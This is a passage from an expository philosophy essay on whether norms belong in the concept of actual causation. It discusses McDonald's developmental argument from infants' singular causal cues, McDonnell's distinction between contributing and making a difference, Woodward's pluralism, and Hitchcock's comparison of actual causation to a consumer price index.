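### Learning causes from single episodes

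The other reason McDonald considers comes from *Cause and Norm*. If people would have no use for a non-selective concept of actual causation, they presumably don't have one. There would then be little reason to call a relation that doesn't depend on norms "actual causation".

McDonald thinks Hitchcock and Knobe's argument wrongly assumes that people have a concept only because it is useful to them. They might instead have it because of how they learn. Much early learning about causes relies on what she calls singular cues, which someone can pick up by watching a single event. They include two things touching and one event coming just before another.

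The psychologist Albert Michotte demonstrated this in 1946. When one shape moves across a screen, touches another and stops, and the second immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see the first shape launch the second. The impression disappears if the gap between the shapes is too large or the delay before the second one moves is too long.

Viewers can notice that one thing has bumped into another just by looking, without applying a norm. To apply a norm, they would also have to treat what they see as an instance of some type, because norms of every kind concern types of event, action or mechanism.

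McDonald therefore proposes that children begin with a concept of actual causation that contains no norms. They later extend it to include counterfactual dependence, frequencies and norms, until it becomes the adult concept. Her main evidence is that people rely on singular cues in their earliest causal learning, and she cites a study of newborns.

McDonald thinks this history favours a theory of causation without norms, even if the adult concept is selective. A defender of such a theory can say that children and adults refer to the same relation and that adults have merely acquired more ways of recognising it. A defender of a theory with norms must either claim that the infant's concept includes norms, for which there is no evidence, or explain how the word came to refer to something else. If the adult concept isn't selective, the case for a theory with norms is weaker still.

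The proposal is speculative, and McDonald acknowledges that norms might affect which cues infants notice. But it undermines the inference from "we would have no use for this concept" to "we do not have it". It is compatible with the claim that selection is useful, because Hitchcock and Knobe never said that people acquired the concept for its usefulness.

It may also help where the 2009 argument is weakest. Suzy's stone touches the bottle and Billy's never does, so a concept based on contact would distinguish them without reference to norms or interventions. Jack and the Queen are harder to distinguish this way, because neither touched the dead plant and nothing visible happened in either living room that could serve as a cue. Norms therefore seem to matter most in the cases least like the collisions children begin with.

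### How egalitarian are the egalitarians?

Both sides of the dispute have so far assumed that we know what an egalitarian concept of causation would be. In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, Neil McDonnell argues that philosophers have treated two concepts as one. An event makes a contribution if it affects the outcome in any way. It makes a difference if it accounts for the change that interests us, such as a window breaking instead of staying whole.

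McDonnell's evidence comes partly from Lewis. Suppose a dog barks while Suzy and Billy throw stones at a window. The sound makes the glass vibrate a little, so the window breaks a tiny bit differently. If we count the slightest change as producing a different event, the bark is a cause of the breaking. Lewis thought this absurd and rejected that way of counting events. But the bark contributed something, and McDonnell points out that a philosopher who wants to include every cause, however uninteresting, has no obvious reason to leave it out.

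The same ambiguity could explain why philosophers disagree about a firing squad of eight in which each bullet would have been fatal on its own. Every member contributed to the death, but none made a difference to whether the prisoner died.

McDonnell doesn't say which concept philosophers should study, but the distinction makes it harder to argue that the ordinary concept is egalitarian. If "egalitarian" means counting every contribution, hardly anyone talks that way, because every barking dog would be a cause. If it means counting everything that made a difference of the relevant kind, people's interests already help determine which kind is relevant. So the choice is not simply between a concept free of human interests and a selective one, though this doesn't establish that norms about pens belong to the concept.

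### One question among many

Woodward thinks it is a mistake to look for a single concept of causation, because people ask many different questions about causes. They may want to know what a drug does overall, what it does by one route, or which of several factors was the best to change. On his view, selection judgements answer only one of these questions, so we can't learn anything about the others from the fact that norms affect the answer to that one.

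This would dissolve Bebb and Beebee's problem. The question people choose depends on their interests, but its correct answer can be as objective as any other. Norms seem to threaten causation in general only if judgements about particular events are the basis of all other causal judgements, and Woodward sees no reason to think they are.

He expects that people who select one factor would usually agree that the others were causes too, though he knows of no published experiment on this. Clarke and colleagues' results cast some doubt on his expectation. They asked whether Greta's driving was "one of the causes", which is close to the question he has in mind, and most people did not agree. The prompt about physics raised the average above the midpoint, which suggests that people can answer a different question but don't easily recognise that someone is asking it.

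### Hitchcock's price index

Hitchcock had reached a similar position in 2007. He distinguished actual causation from other causal concepts, whereas Fischer later divided actual causation itself into three. Philosophers such as Lewis want a relation that is as objective as causal structure but has the simple form "C caused E", like the everyday verdicts people use to assign praise and blame. Hitchcock suspects that no relation has both features, and he thinks we could do without one, since causal structure is enough for prediction and intervention.

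In an interview with Richard Marshall, Hitchcock said that seeing actual causation as one specialised concept makes giving norms a role in it "much more palatable". Decision theory, for example, does not need the concept of actual causation. Lewis based his theory of rational choice on what an action would bring about, without using his own theory of causation.

Hitchcock compares actual causation to a consumer price index. Suppose the price of beef rises by 30%, the price of pork falls by 10% and the price of tofu stays the same. For a household that spends equal amounts on beef and pork, prices have risen by 10%. They have fallen by 10% for one that buys only pork, and haven't changed for one that buys only tofu. To compute a single index, economists must assume something about what people buy, which depends partly on their religion and moral beliefs. The price changes are still real, and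 the index is a useful summary of them. Similarly, a statement about what caused an event summarises a complicated causal structure, and norms help determine what goes into the summary.

On this view, norms can affect whether one event is the actual cause of another without affecting what depends on what. This isn't a problem for scientists and planners, because they can work from the causal structure. It is harder for courts, which need a short answer about a particular event and may want it before they consider who was at fault. The analogy with a price index is also weakest here. Economists can publish the assumptions behind an index, so anyone who buys different things can adjust the figure, but people who say that Jack killed the plant don't usually mention the norms behind their judgement and may not know that they are relying on any.
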